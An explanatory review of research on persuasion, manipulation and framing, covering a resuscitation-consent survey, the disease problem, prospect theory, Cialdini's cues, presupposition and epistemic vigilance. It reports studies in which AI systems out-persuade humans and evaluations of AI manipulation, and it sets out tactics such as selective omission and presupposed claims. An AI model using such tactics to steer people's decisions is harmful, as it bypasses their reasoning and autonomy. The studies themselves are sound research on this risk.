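# How persuasive language changes human judgement, and whether a highly capable speaker could change a high-stakes decision

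## What persuasion, manipulation and framing are, and how their effects are measured

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by any means short of force. Economists have studied it in advertising and elections, psychologists in laboratories, and philosophers as a moral problem about consent. Most of the experiments concern small choices. It is less clear whether a highly capable speaker, human or AI, could use the same effects to change a high-stakes decision, meaning one with large and hard-to-reverse consequences for the chooser or others.

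Suppose a woman's elderly mother is in a coma. The doctor explains that further treatment will probably not help, that the mother's heart or breathing may soon stop, and that the family may decide against resuscitation. He thinks resuscitation would be a mistake but feels he cannot say so outright, so he relies on one carefully chosen sentence. *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR* (Inarimori and Maeda, 2026) tested a similar scene in an online survey of adults in Japan (DNAR stands for "do not attempt resuscitation"). Some participants read that resuscitation might prolong the mother's life slightly, and others read that it might make her suffer even more. The rest of the doctor's speech stayed the same. In the first group, 53% declined resuscitation, compared with 79% in the second.

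The doctor's sentence is persuasion in a broad sense. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence, defines persuasion as any message from a sender with an interest in changing what the receiver does, whether or not the message carries information. The definition excludes payment and outright coercion. It includes a leaflet that explains a ballot measure and a perfume advertisement that contains no facts.

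Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, as a guilt trip does. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and regards it as still poorly understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most rival accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Experiments need only a working definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them.

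Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. A doctor would deceive the daughter by telling her that declining resuscitation guarantees a painless death while knowing that it doesn't. Coercion means forcing a choice by removing the alternatives or attaching a threat to them. A hospital would coerce the daughter if it refused to keep treating the mother until the daughter signed.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has the equivalent 10% fatality rate. The resuscitation survey does not quite fit this definition because the two groups learned different facts. In a follow-up experiment, Inarimori and Maeda gave everyone both facts and varied only the order. The share who declined then hardly differed (73%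 and 76%), so most of the original gap probably came from which fact the doctor chose to mention.

A person's susceptibility is how far their judgement moves in response to what others say. "Cognitive permeability" is a loose name for it.

### Some people, most people, one person

Discussions of persuasion often confuse three claims: that a speaker can persuade some people, shift most people's views a little, or persuade one chosen person on one chosen decision. A fraudster who writes to ten thousand strangers needs only a few to reply, but someone who wants a particular judge to free a particular prisoner has to persuade that judge. Whether a very able speaker could change a given high-stakes decision depends only on the third claim, which is the hardest to test.

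An average change in belief can hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" with a language model, an AI system trained on text that can hold a written conversation. Participants reported their belief after every message, and a clustering method divided them into two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in one group moved by an average of 0.04 in the model's direction, and the 40 in the other moved by an average of 0.44. The average over all 84 is about 0.23, but hardly anyone in either group moved by that much. The sample is small, and the method divides any data into as many groups as the analyst requests, so the boundary between the groups may be less sharp than it looks, but it would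 still be misleading to say that most people moved by a quarter of the scale.

Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, explain why experiments cannot be used to identify which individuals a message persuaded. They divide an audience into people who would act anyway, people who would not act even after the message, and people who act only because of it. There may also be contrarians, who do the opposite of what the message urges, so a net gain of ten people in a hundred could mean that fifteen moved towards the speaker and five moved away. If there are no contrarians, researchers can use a trial to estimate the size of the persuadable group. Even then, they cannot tell who belongs to it, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message.

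Results on people who began as opponents are more relevant to persuading a particular person chosen in advance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired members of the British public with AI systems or human persuaders, ranging from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters, for text conversations about UK policy. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% after talking to a human. That is a lot for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Even so, an attempt to persuade one opponent chosen in advance would have failed slightly more often than not, even though the answers had no consequences. Some of the 48% might also have changed their minds without hearing any argument.

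### How researchers measure an effect

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference in attitude or action between people who received it and a control group. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake ordinary drift for persuasion, since people often answer a question differently the second time. In the policy experiments, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Ordinary survey workers acting as persuaders moved agreement by 4.7 percentage points more than the neutral chat did.

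The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues compared AI conversations with a set of information cards that also favoured one side. Their result is therefore the difference between the effects of a conversation and of one-sided reading, and a comparison with no message might have given a larger effect. The first resuscitation experiment had no neutral version of the doctor's speech, so the difference it found combines any effect of the hopeful sentence with any effect of the grim one.

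Studies report effects in several units, which are easy to confuse. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, a 10-point shift gives a d of 0.5. Researchers can use d to compare results from a seven-point questionnaire with results from a 100-point slider, but the same 10-point shift would give a d of 1 in a population whose scores had a standard deviation of 10.

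Odds ratios are easier to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When 53% of people decline resuscitation, the odds are about 1.1 to 1, and when 79% decline, they are about 3.8 to 1. Inarimori and Maeda's odds ratio of 3.42 compares these two odds. The odds more than tripled, but the share of people who declined rose by about half. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported that GPT-4, using personal information about its opponent, raised the odds of higher agreement after a debate by 81.2% compared with a human debater. At those odds, 1.81 to 1, the AI was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons in which it and the human were not equally persuasive. The confidence interval on the increase in odds, 26% to 161%, corresponds to between 56% and 72% of those comparisons.

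A small change in a group can also reflect a shortage of people left to persuade. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore report results, where they can, as a persuasion rate: the percentage who change their behaviour among people who receive a message and do not already agree with it. For a yes-or-no action the formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

Here yT and yC are the shares who act in the treatment and control groups, eT and eC are the shares who receive the message in each, and y0 is the share who would act with no message. In their worked example, mailed reminders to vote raise turnout by only one percentage point, but if 10% of the treatment group received a reminder and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Jun and Lee's *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that this measure generally fails to recover the true causal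 rate and often overstates it.

Besides a unit, researchers must choose an outcome to measure, which can be an attitude, a stated intention or an action. An attitude is a rating of agreement. A stated intention is what people say they would do. The resuscitation survey measured only stated intentions, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers. An action, such as a signature or a payment, has consequences outside the questionnaire.

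Persuasion can affect attitudes and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the experiment with the larger rise, support for the petition went up by only 0.15 standardised units and support for the organisation behind it by 0.18. Across versions of the conversation, the effect on attitudes was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing (0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other). These are too few versions to rule out a moderate link, but the results don't justify inferring changes in action from changes in attitude.

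### From an average shift to a changed decision

Suppose people act once their support passes 50 on a 100-point scale, and suppose support follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20. If the average is 40, about 31% of people act. A persuader who raises everyone's support by 10 points increases that share to 50%. If the average is 20, the same 10-point shift increases the share who act from 7% to 16%.

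| Average support before | Act before | Act after | Gain | Cohen's d | Odds ratio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31% | 50% | 19 points | 0.5 | 2.2 | 28% |
| 20 | 7% | 16% | 9 points | 0.5 | 2.6 | 10% |

Cohen's d is the same in both rows, and the odds ratio is larger in the row where fewer decisions change. Whether a shift in judgement changes a decision therefore depends on how close the person already was to the threshold. A 10-point shift takes someone at 45 across it but leaves someone at 20 below it, with the same decision as before.

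The model is crude, since it lets scores fall below zero and moves everyone equally. Uneven movement of the kind Moore and colleagues found would change the results slightly. If half the audience moved 20 points and the other half not at all, the share who act would still reach 50% from a starting average of 40. From a starting average of 20, it would reach 19%, compared with 16% if everyone moved equally. When an audience starts far from the point of acting, a few large shifts therefore lead more people to act than many small ones.

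Field and survey results are broadly consistent with the idea that persuasion depends on where a person starts. In the petition experiments, attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found high persuasion rates for doorstep campaigns to raise turnout, but warn that many of these took place in local elections, where voters are likely to be less committed than in presidential ones. In the resuscitation survey, respondents who read the hopeful sentence split almost evenly, so many of them may have been close enough to undecided for one remark to change their answer. A daughter who had promised her mother years earlier to try everything would be much further from undecided.

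### Four views of how persuasion works

Researchers disagree about what produces these shifts. Some think wording and cues steer judgement, because people interpret messages using shortcuts that a speaker can exploit. Maillat and Oswald, in *Constraining context*, cite the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. More than two-thirds of people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Others think people are hard to fool because of epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which they test what they hear and who is telling them. A third view is that people change their minds because of the facts and arguments a speaker supplies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this view with 76,977 participants and 19 language models. A fourth view is that trust and dependence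 matter more than eloquence, so a family doctor or a spouse can change a decision that no stranger could. The 2026 contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues left this possibility open, because every persuader in them was a stranger to the listener.

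## The view that wording and cues steer judgement

Many psychologists think people work out part of what they want at the moment of choosing, from whatever description of the options is in front of them. If so, two descriptions of the same choice can produce different preferences, and whoever words the choice influences the outcome without lying or giving a reason. If people instead came to a choice with their preferences already formed, a speaker could only appeal to those preferences or supply facts that bear on them.

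The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave this idea its best-known form. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they divide a choice into two phases. The chooser first forms a representation of the options and their possible outcomes, then values the options as represented. A speaker's wording affects the first phase, so it can change a person's decision without changing their values.

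The clearest evidence for this view comes from a problem with a right answer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 students saw the two combinations written out, all of them chose the better one. In a version with smaller sums and real payments to one participant in ten, 60% still picked the worse pair.

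The 73% answered each question as the experimenters had presented it, and few of them added the two together, so it is hard to argue that they had a settled preference for the worse deal. Tversky and Kahneman think this is typical. People would like their preferences not to depend on the wording, but they are usually unaware of other wordings, so nothing prompts them to check.

### The disease problem

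In the best-known framing experiment, students read about two programmes to fight an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read descriptions in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
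| Chose the sure option | 72% | 22% |
| Chose the gamble | 28% | 78% |

The sure option has the same outcome in both columns, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. The gambles also match. Yet the share of students who chose the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

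### Prospect theory

In the standard economic theory of risky choice, a person multiplies the value they place on each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Rewording the options should make no difference if the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, changes the standard theory in three ways.

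- People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually the situation they regard as normal. The "saved" wording suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, so survivors are gains. The "die" wording suggests one at which nobody has died yet, so deaths are losses.
- Sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses.
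- Losses have more impact than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion.

The theory also includes a rule for how people distort probabilities, but the reversal appears without it. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for the value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, and the multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Both numbers are median estimates from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles for money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

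In the "saved" wording, the sure option is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving all 600 is worth 600^0.88, or about 278, so a one-third chance of it is worth about 93, and the sure option is preferred. In the "die" wording, before the loss-aversion multiplier is applied, the sure option counts as a loss of 400^0.88, or about 195. The gamble counts as a loss of two-thirds of 278, or about 186, which is smaller, so the preference reverses. Multiplying both losses by 2.25 gives about 439 and 418, which leaves the order unchanged. The reversal therefore comes entirely from diminishing sensitivity, and loss aversion, the most famous part of the theory, plays no role in it.

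The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a speaker could achieve through wording. Suppose the sure option saved some number of people other than 200. People would choose it over the gamble if it saved more than about 172 people in the "saved" wording, or more than about 222 in the "die" wording. A change of wording can therefore reverse the choice only if the sure option saves between about 172 and 222 people. Whichever wording was used, people would reject a sure option that saved 100 and choose one that saved 400. Including the distortion of probabilities that Tversky and Kahneman estimated widens the range to roughly 174 to 287. On this theory, wording matters most when the person choosing already values the options almost equally.

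Speakers with something to gain seem to understand reference points. When American legislators considered letting shops pass on the cost of processing credit cards, the card industry asked for the price difference to be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The two prices are the same under either label, but "discount" makes the higher price the normal one, so paying cash feels like a gain, while "surcharge" makes the lower price normal, so using a card feels like a loss.

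A speaker can also influence which past events a listener connects with a decision. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost either a $10 note or a ticket they had bought for $10. Of those who imagined losing the note, 88% said they would still pay $10 for a ticket, but only 46% of those who imagined losing the ticket said they would buy another. The loss was $10 either way, but people who imagined losing the ticket seem to have counted the price of the play as $20.

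Some of the best support for reference points comes from animals. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes an experiment in which starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven. They then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets are a gain for a bird expecting one and a loss for a bird expecting seven, and the starlings' choices shifted in much the way human choices do. Starlings cannot read anything into a speaker's wording, so the result suggests that expectations alone can produce this pattern. The experiment does not show that a sentence can set a person's expectations as firmly as training set the birds'.

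### The size and reliability of framing effects

The framing effect in the disease problem is one of the more dependable findings in psychology, although the first experiment overstated its size. Kühberger puts the effect at a Cohen's d of about 0.60. That value comes from the Many Labs project, which ran the same set of classic experiments on 36 groups of participants and published the results regardless of outcome. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems found that 63% of people chose the sure option when the wording described gains and 41% when it described losses. That gap of 22 percentage points is less than half the 50-point gap in the original experiment. A 2022 project that varied the numbers, subject matter and layout found an average gap of about 26 points.

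The largest test was part of COVIDiSTRESS, an online survey that ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, from March to May 2020. It included the disease problem and asked people to imagine the disease in their own country. Kühberger cites an analysis of over 100,000 respondents in 49 countries that found an effect of 0.61 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) excluded more of the responses, leaving 88,181 people in 47 countries, and reported a d of 0.69. The effect was slightly larger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus, smaller among those who recognised the problem from elsewhere, and different in size between countries. The researchers recruited through social media and nearly three-quarters of the participants were women, so the sample does not represent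 any country's population, but it is far more varied than a classroom of students.

These figures apply to one kind of framing, in which people choose between a sure thing and a gamble of equal average value. Someone trying to persuade others more often uses message framing, which stresses either the benefits of acting ("If you have the scan, you are more likely to catch a cancer early") or the risks of not acting ("If you skip the scan, you are more likely to miss one"). The evidence that this works is weak. Kühberger cites meta-analyses with effects of about d = 0.10 on persuasiveness, and a review of 24 randomised trials on cancer prevention and screening that found little beyond a short-term increase in screening from messages stressing the risks of not acting.

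Describing a single feature favourably, such as calling minced beef 80% lean instead of 20% fat, affects opinions more clearly than intentions. In a meta-analysis of 25 food studies, positive wording raised attitudes by 0.82 standardised units and intentions by only 0.05. When people could taste a product as well as read about it, the effect of the label shrank or disappeared. Participants in the disease problem have only the description to judge by, which may partly explain why wording affects their answers so reliably.

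### Whether the wording carries information

The experiments above seem to show people making a mistake, since the same choice ought to get the same answer however it is described. The main criticism of this interpretation is that a sensible listener may take the descriptions to mean different things.

Psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. People tend to call a glass "half full" when it was empty before and "half empty" when it was full, so a listener can learn something about the glass's history from the phrase. Similarly, a listener who hears "200 people will be saved" can infer that 200 is more than anyone expected, or that the speaker favours the programme. It is rational to use this evidence, but an insincere speaker can exploit it by choosing the hopeful phrase when there is no reason for hope.

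The framing effect may also arise because the sure option is only half described. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both of its outcomes. Some readers may take the phrase to mean that *at least* 200 will survive, which would make the sure option better than the gamble. "400 people will die" could likewise be read as at least 400, which would make it worse. Several earlier experiments found that the framing effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the survivors and the dead. But most of these experiments were small, with fewer than 100 people reading the complete descriptions.

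*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied the wording and which facts the descriptions included. For the disease, a complete description in the "saved" wording stated how many people would be saved and how many would not be saved. In the "die" wording, it stated how many would not die and how many would die. The table shows the share who chose the gamble in four of the nine combinations.

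| Facts about the sure option | Facts about the gamble | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version (survivors in one wording, deaths in the other) | Both outcomes | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both sides | Both outcomes | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Good side only | Bad outcome only | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Bad side only | Good outcome only | 62.0% | 82.3% |

In a comparison involving 477 people, complete descriptions reduced the effect of wording from about 24 percentage points to 10. An earlier experiment by DeKay and a colleague had a similar result.

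Leaving facts out had a much larger effect than changing the verb. With the "saved" wording, between 11% and 62% of people chose the gamble, depending on which half of each option the description mentioned. With the "die" wording, the range was 21% to 82%. Results from the resuscitation survey in Japan were consistent with this. A speaker who wants to steer a choice would therefore do better to choose which facts to mention than to look for a cleverer phrase. The effect of leaving facts out should also be easier to undo, because the listener can ask for them.

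None of the usual explanations fully accounts for DeKay's results. Prospect theory allows for an effect that persists when the options are described completely, because "saved" and "die" could still set different reference points. But it has no rule for how people should treat a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved", or for what they infer when a description omits half the facts. Those omissions caused the largest shifts.

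Fuzzy-trace theory deals with omissions better. Its proponents think people reduce numbers to their gist. In the "saved" wording, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will", so the sure option looks better. In the "die" wording, the options become "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will", so the gamble looks better. Proponents of the similar explicated valence account think people register whether a description sounds good, bad or mixed, and prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad. Both theories predict most of the pattern in DeKay's data. However, complete descriptions of both options sound mixed, so the versions of the theories that DeKay took from earlier work predict that the wording will have no effect.

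Reading "200" as "at least 200" also cannot explain the 10 points that remain when the description is complete, because readers then have nothing to fill in. It may explain some of the rest of the effect.

DeKay's solution is to adjust the valence account so that "400 people will not be saved" counts as less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay estimated that people gave such negative phrases about 61% of the usual contrast in valence, which implies that the effect under complete description should be about 39% of the standard effect. The observed figure was about 42%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 61% was estimated from the same data and DeKay had not registered this version of the theory in advance. However, the same adjustment fit the earlier experiment better than its rivals did.

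The experiment does little to rule out Sher and McKenzie's explanation. Even a complete description has to use either "saved" or "die", and a listener could still take the verb as a hint about what the speaker thinks. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a coin toss had determined the wording, since a verb picked at random is no evidence of the speaker's opinion.

### Two routes to persuasion

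Framing is only one way a speaker might influence people without giving them better reasons. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed a more general theory, the elaboration likelihood model, in which a message can change someone's mind by two routes. People who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route. They examine the arguments, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's title or the number of arguments.

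A doctor offers the daughter an argument by telling her that patients in her mother's condition rarely leave hospital after resuscitation. If the doctor says "Our most senior consultant would decline," that is a cue, which could still persuade her if she were too exhausted to follow the medical details.

In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague told university students about a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some students believed it would begin the next year and affect them, and others believed it was ten years away. Students who expected to take the exam were influenced more by the quality of the arguments, while the others were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

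Later tests of the model gave mixed results. One prediction is that people who enjoy thinking will be more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. The third Many Labs project did not find this. Petty and two colleagues then reported that the prediction held under a revised procedure. A replication at several universities also found the effect, but it was much smaller, and there was no clear evidence that the revisions were the reason it appeared.

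Framing effects also vary more consistently with circumstances than with personality. Kühberger reports that they were larger in experiments that put people under time pressure and smaller in those that made people deliberate. Questionnaires about thinking style do not consistently identify who is susceptible. This fits the two-route model if tired or hurried people rely on cues whatever their usual habits. The model also implies that people should attend more closely to arguments when the stakes are high, unless fear, fatigue or a deadline prevents it.

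### Cialdini's cues

In *Influence* (1984), the social psychologist Robert Cialdini groups the cues that sellers and fundraisers use into six principles. Each relies on a rule of thumb that usually serves people well. In the examples below, a financial adviser wants a client to move a pension into a new fund.

| Principle | The rule of thumb | What the adviser might say |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Experts usually know more | "The bank's chief economist has put her own savings in this fund." |
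| Scarcity | Things in short supply are often valuable | "The fund closes to new investors on Friday." |
| Consistency | People should act in line with what they have said or done | "You told me in March that you wanted to take more risk." |
| Social proof | If many people do something, it is probably sensible | "Most of your colleagues have already switched." |
| Reciprocity | People should return favours | "I've waived my fee for today's meeting." |
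| Liking | People can trust those they get on with | "I grew up two streets away from you." |

The steps are clearest for consistency. The adviser first obtains a small commitment that the client can make without giving anything up, such as agreeing in March that some risk is healthy. Later the adviser presents the large request as following from that commitment. To refuse, the client would now have to contradict an earlier statement as well as turn down a fund. With scarcity, the Friday deadline means that a client who refuses also loses the opportunity, and it leaves less time for checking. Loss aversion is a popular explanation for why this works, but research on message framing gives reason for caution, because simply describing inaction as a loss persuades people only slightly more, if at all.

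Some of these tactics have better evidence than others. In a well-known 1975 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, people were more likely to agree to a modest favour after refusing a much larger one. The usual explanation is reciprocity, because the requester seems to have made a concession. A German team replicated the effect more than four decades later. The evidence for social proof is less consistent. Cialdini and two colleagues found that hotel guests reused their towels more often after reading that most other guests did so. Two experiments in German hotels found that this message worked no better than an ordinary environmental one, although a later pooled analysis of the studies favoured a small effect.

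Following a cue, like responding to wording, isn't always a mistake. If the chief economist has invested her own savings, that is some evidence about the fund. The adviser's statement steers the client improperly only if it is false or makes the client give the cue more weight than it deserves. If adding an expert's name to a message increases agreement in an experiment, that result alone doesn't show whether the response was irrational or reasonable.

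### Presupposition

A speaker can also avoid scrutiny by putting a claim in a presupposition, something the speaker treats as already agreed, where the listener is unlikely to look for it. For example, the doctor might ask the daughter, "When you sign the form, would you like the chaplain to be there?" The question is about the chaplain, but its wording presupposes that she will sign.

*Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021) explains how presuppositions might escape a listener's scrutiny. When a speaker asserts something openly, the listener recognises an attempt to change their beliefs and checks the claim. A presupposition looks like shared knowledge, so the listener sees no need to check it. Conversation also moves too fast for anyone to examine every part of a sentence, and the listener has to accept the presupposition, at least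 for the moment, to understand the rest. For example, an Italian advertisement told readers that it was time for their first Audi. The word "first" presupposes that they will buy more, which would sound absurd if the company stated it directly.

Maillat and Oswald (2009), in *Defining Manipulative Discourse*, give a broader account of the same process. They think a manipulator controls which background assumptions a listener uses to interpret a statement, so that the listener reaches a satisfactory interpretation before an awkward fact comes to mind. In one of their examples, a man persuades a seriously ill friend who is terrified of needles to go to hospital for a promising new treatment, without mentioning that it involves injections. He has his friend's interests at heart and need not lie, but he leaves out the fact most likely to make his friend refuse.

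Behavioural experiments give some support to the idea that people are less likely to notice a false claim when it is presupposed. The question about Moses and the Ark presupposes that Moses took the animals. When researchers reworded it as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which makes the false part the focus of the sentence, people noticed the error more often.

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found a more lasting effect in 1975. She showed 150 students a short film in which a car hits a pram. She then asked some of them a direct question about something that was not in the film, such as "Did you see a schoolbus in the film?" She asked others a question that assumed it was there, such as "Did you see the children getting on the schoolbus?" A week later, all of them answered the direct questions. Students who had first heard the questions with the false assumption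 answered wrongly 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those who had first heard the direct ones.

A 2017 experiment by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues complicates the explanation that people process presuppositions superficially. New information produced a stronger electrical brain response, of a kind associated with processing effort, when a sentence presupposed it than when a sentence asserted it. Superficial processing should have required less effort. Lombardi Vallauri suggests that the extra effort goes into searching memory for something that isn't there, which leaves less attention for judging whether the claim is true. That would reconcile the two sets of results, but it remains untested because nobody has yet identified a brain signal for critical evaluation.

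Persuasive speakers use the technique. In a collection of Italian texts, Lombardi Vallauri and a colleague found that implicit expressions of doubtful claims, including presuppositions, made up 21% of the political speeches and 0.08% of the university lectures. These counts depend on the researchers' judgement of which claims are doubtful, and they don't measure whether the technique persuades anyone.

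The experiments involve errors about details that participants had little reason to care about, such as a bus in a film or the name of a biblical figure. A daughter deciding about her mother's treatment has a strong reason to notice that she has not agreed to sign anything, and researchers who stress epistemic vigilance would expect her to object.

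## The view that people are hard to fool

People who read the disease problem have never heard of the disease, so they have no earlier opinion for the wording to contradict. Persuaders usually face people who already have opinions, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such people are hard to persuade. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviews evidence from psychology and social science and concludes that people have effective ways of checking what others tell them. He developed the argument in a book, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

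Mercier accepts that people hold many false beliefs, but in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he says they more often reject true claims than accept false ones. People who distrust vaccines, for example, have all heard the medical case for them. If he is right, the main obstacle for any persuader, honest or not, is that listeners ignore much of what they hear.

### The evolutionary argument

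Mercier begins with an argument about animal signals that the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague made in the 1970s and 1980s, and applies it to human speech.

1. Speakers talk in order to affect listeners, and a falsehood sometimes serves that purpose better than the truth.
2. If listening did people more harm than good, natural selection would favour those who ignored speech, just as animals living in dark caves can lose their sight.
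3. People do listen. They depend on what others tell them far more than any other ape does.
4. Listening must therefore have benefited people on average, even though some speakers had reason to mislead them.
5. That benefit could last only if listeners rejected enough of the harmful messages to make the rest worth hearing.

The idea of epistemic vigilance comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which Mercier co-wrote. On this account, people's checks on what they are told evolved together with language and operate while a listener is still working out what a sentence means. The paper compares these checks to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing.

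Mercier thinks that the ancestors of humans began by ignoring almost everything others communicated and accepted more as they got better at checking it, rather than starting out gullible and becoming more suspicious as liars improved. Chimpanzees generally take no notice when someone points to help them find something, and the ancestors of humans may have been similar. If Mercier is right, people who are too tired or distracted to check a claim should stick to what they already believe, and he says that research supports this.

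The two-route model implies instead that tired people rely more on cues. Framing effects are larger under time pressure, which seems to support this. But participants in those experiments had to make a choice and had no earlier opinion, so they could not simply ignore the message.

The evolutionary argument is that listening to others benefits people on average, which could be true even for a person who lost their savings because of one conversation among thousands. The argument therefore gives little reassurance about a single decision that a skilled speaker has targeted. It also concerns the conditions in which people evolved, when they knew most of the people who spoke to them. Mercier agrees that modern conditions are very different, but thinks they mainly lead people to reject too much of what they are told.

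### Four checks on what people hear

Listeners judge a claim's plausibility by comparing it with what they already believe. They have to recall related beliefs to understand a sentence, so noticing a contradiction takes little extra effort. In one type of experiment, people estimate something like the length of the Nile, see the estimate of someone equally well informed, and may then revise their own. On average they move a third of the way toward the other estimate, so someone who guessed 3,000 miles and saw a guess of 6,000 would end up at 4,000. People therefore seem to give their own opinion about twice the weight they give the other person's, although equal weight would be more accurate because both are equally well informed.

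The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the 1990s that people automatically believe what they hear and check it afterwards. His participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the "false" signal, they tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. A similar experiment from 2005 used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants no longer accepted them automatically.

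A listener compares a claim only with the few beliefs that come to mind at that moment, so the listener can miss a fact the speaker leaves out, such as the injections in the example of the friend who feared needles.

**Competence.** Listeners also consider whether the speaker is likely to know the facts. In two experiments, young children heard some informants make accurate statements and others make inaccurate ones. Most four-year-olds expected the accurate informants to stay accurate and trusted them more. But they stopped trusting even a reliable informant who contradicted what the children had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective.

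Adults form some of these impressions very quickly. In a 2006 experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces that they saw either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). This shows that first impressions are stable, but they can still be wrong, which would help a con artist with an honest-looking face.

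**The speaker's interests.** A competent speaker may still want to mislead. Mercier gives the example of poker, where he would not believe his own brother's advice to fold. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. Even the three-year-olds preferred information from a kind informant to that from a malevolent one. Children did not begin to understand that a known liar's statement was false until about age four.

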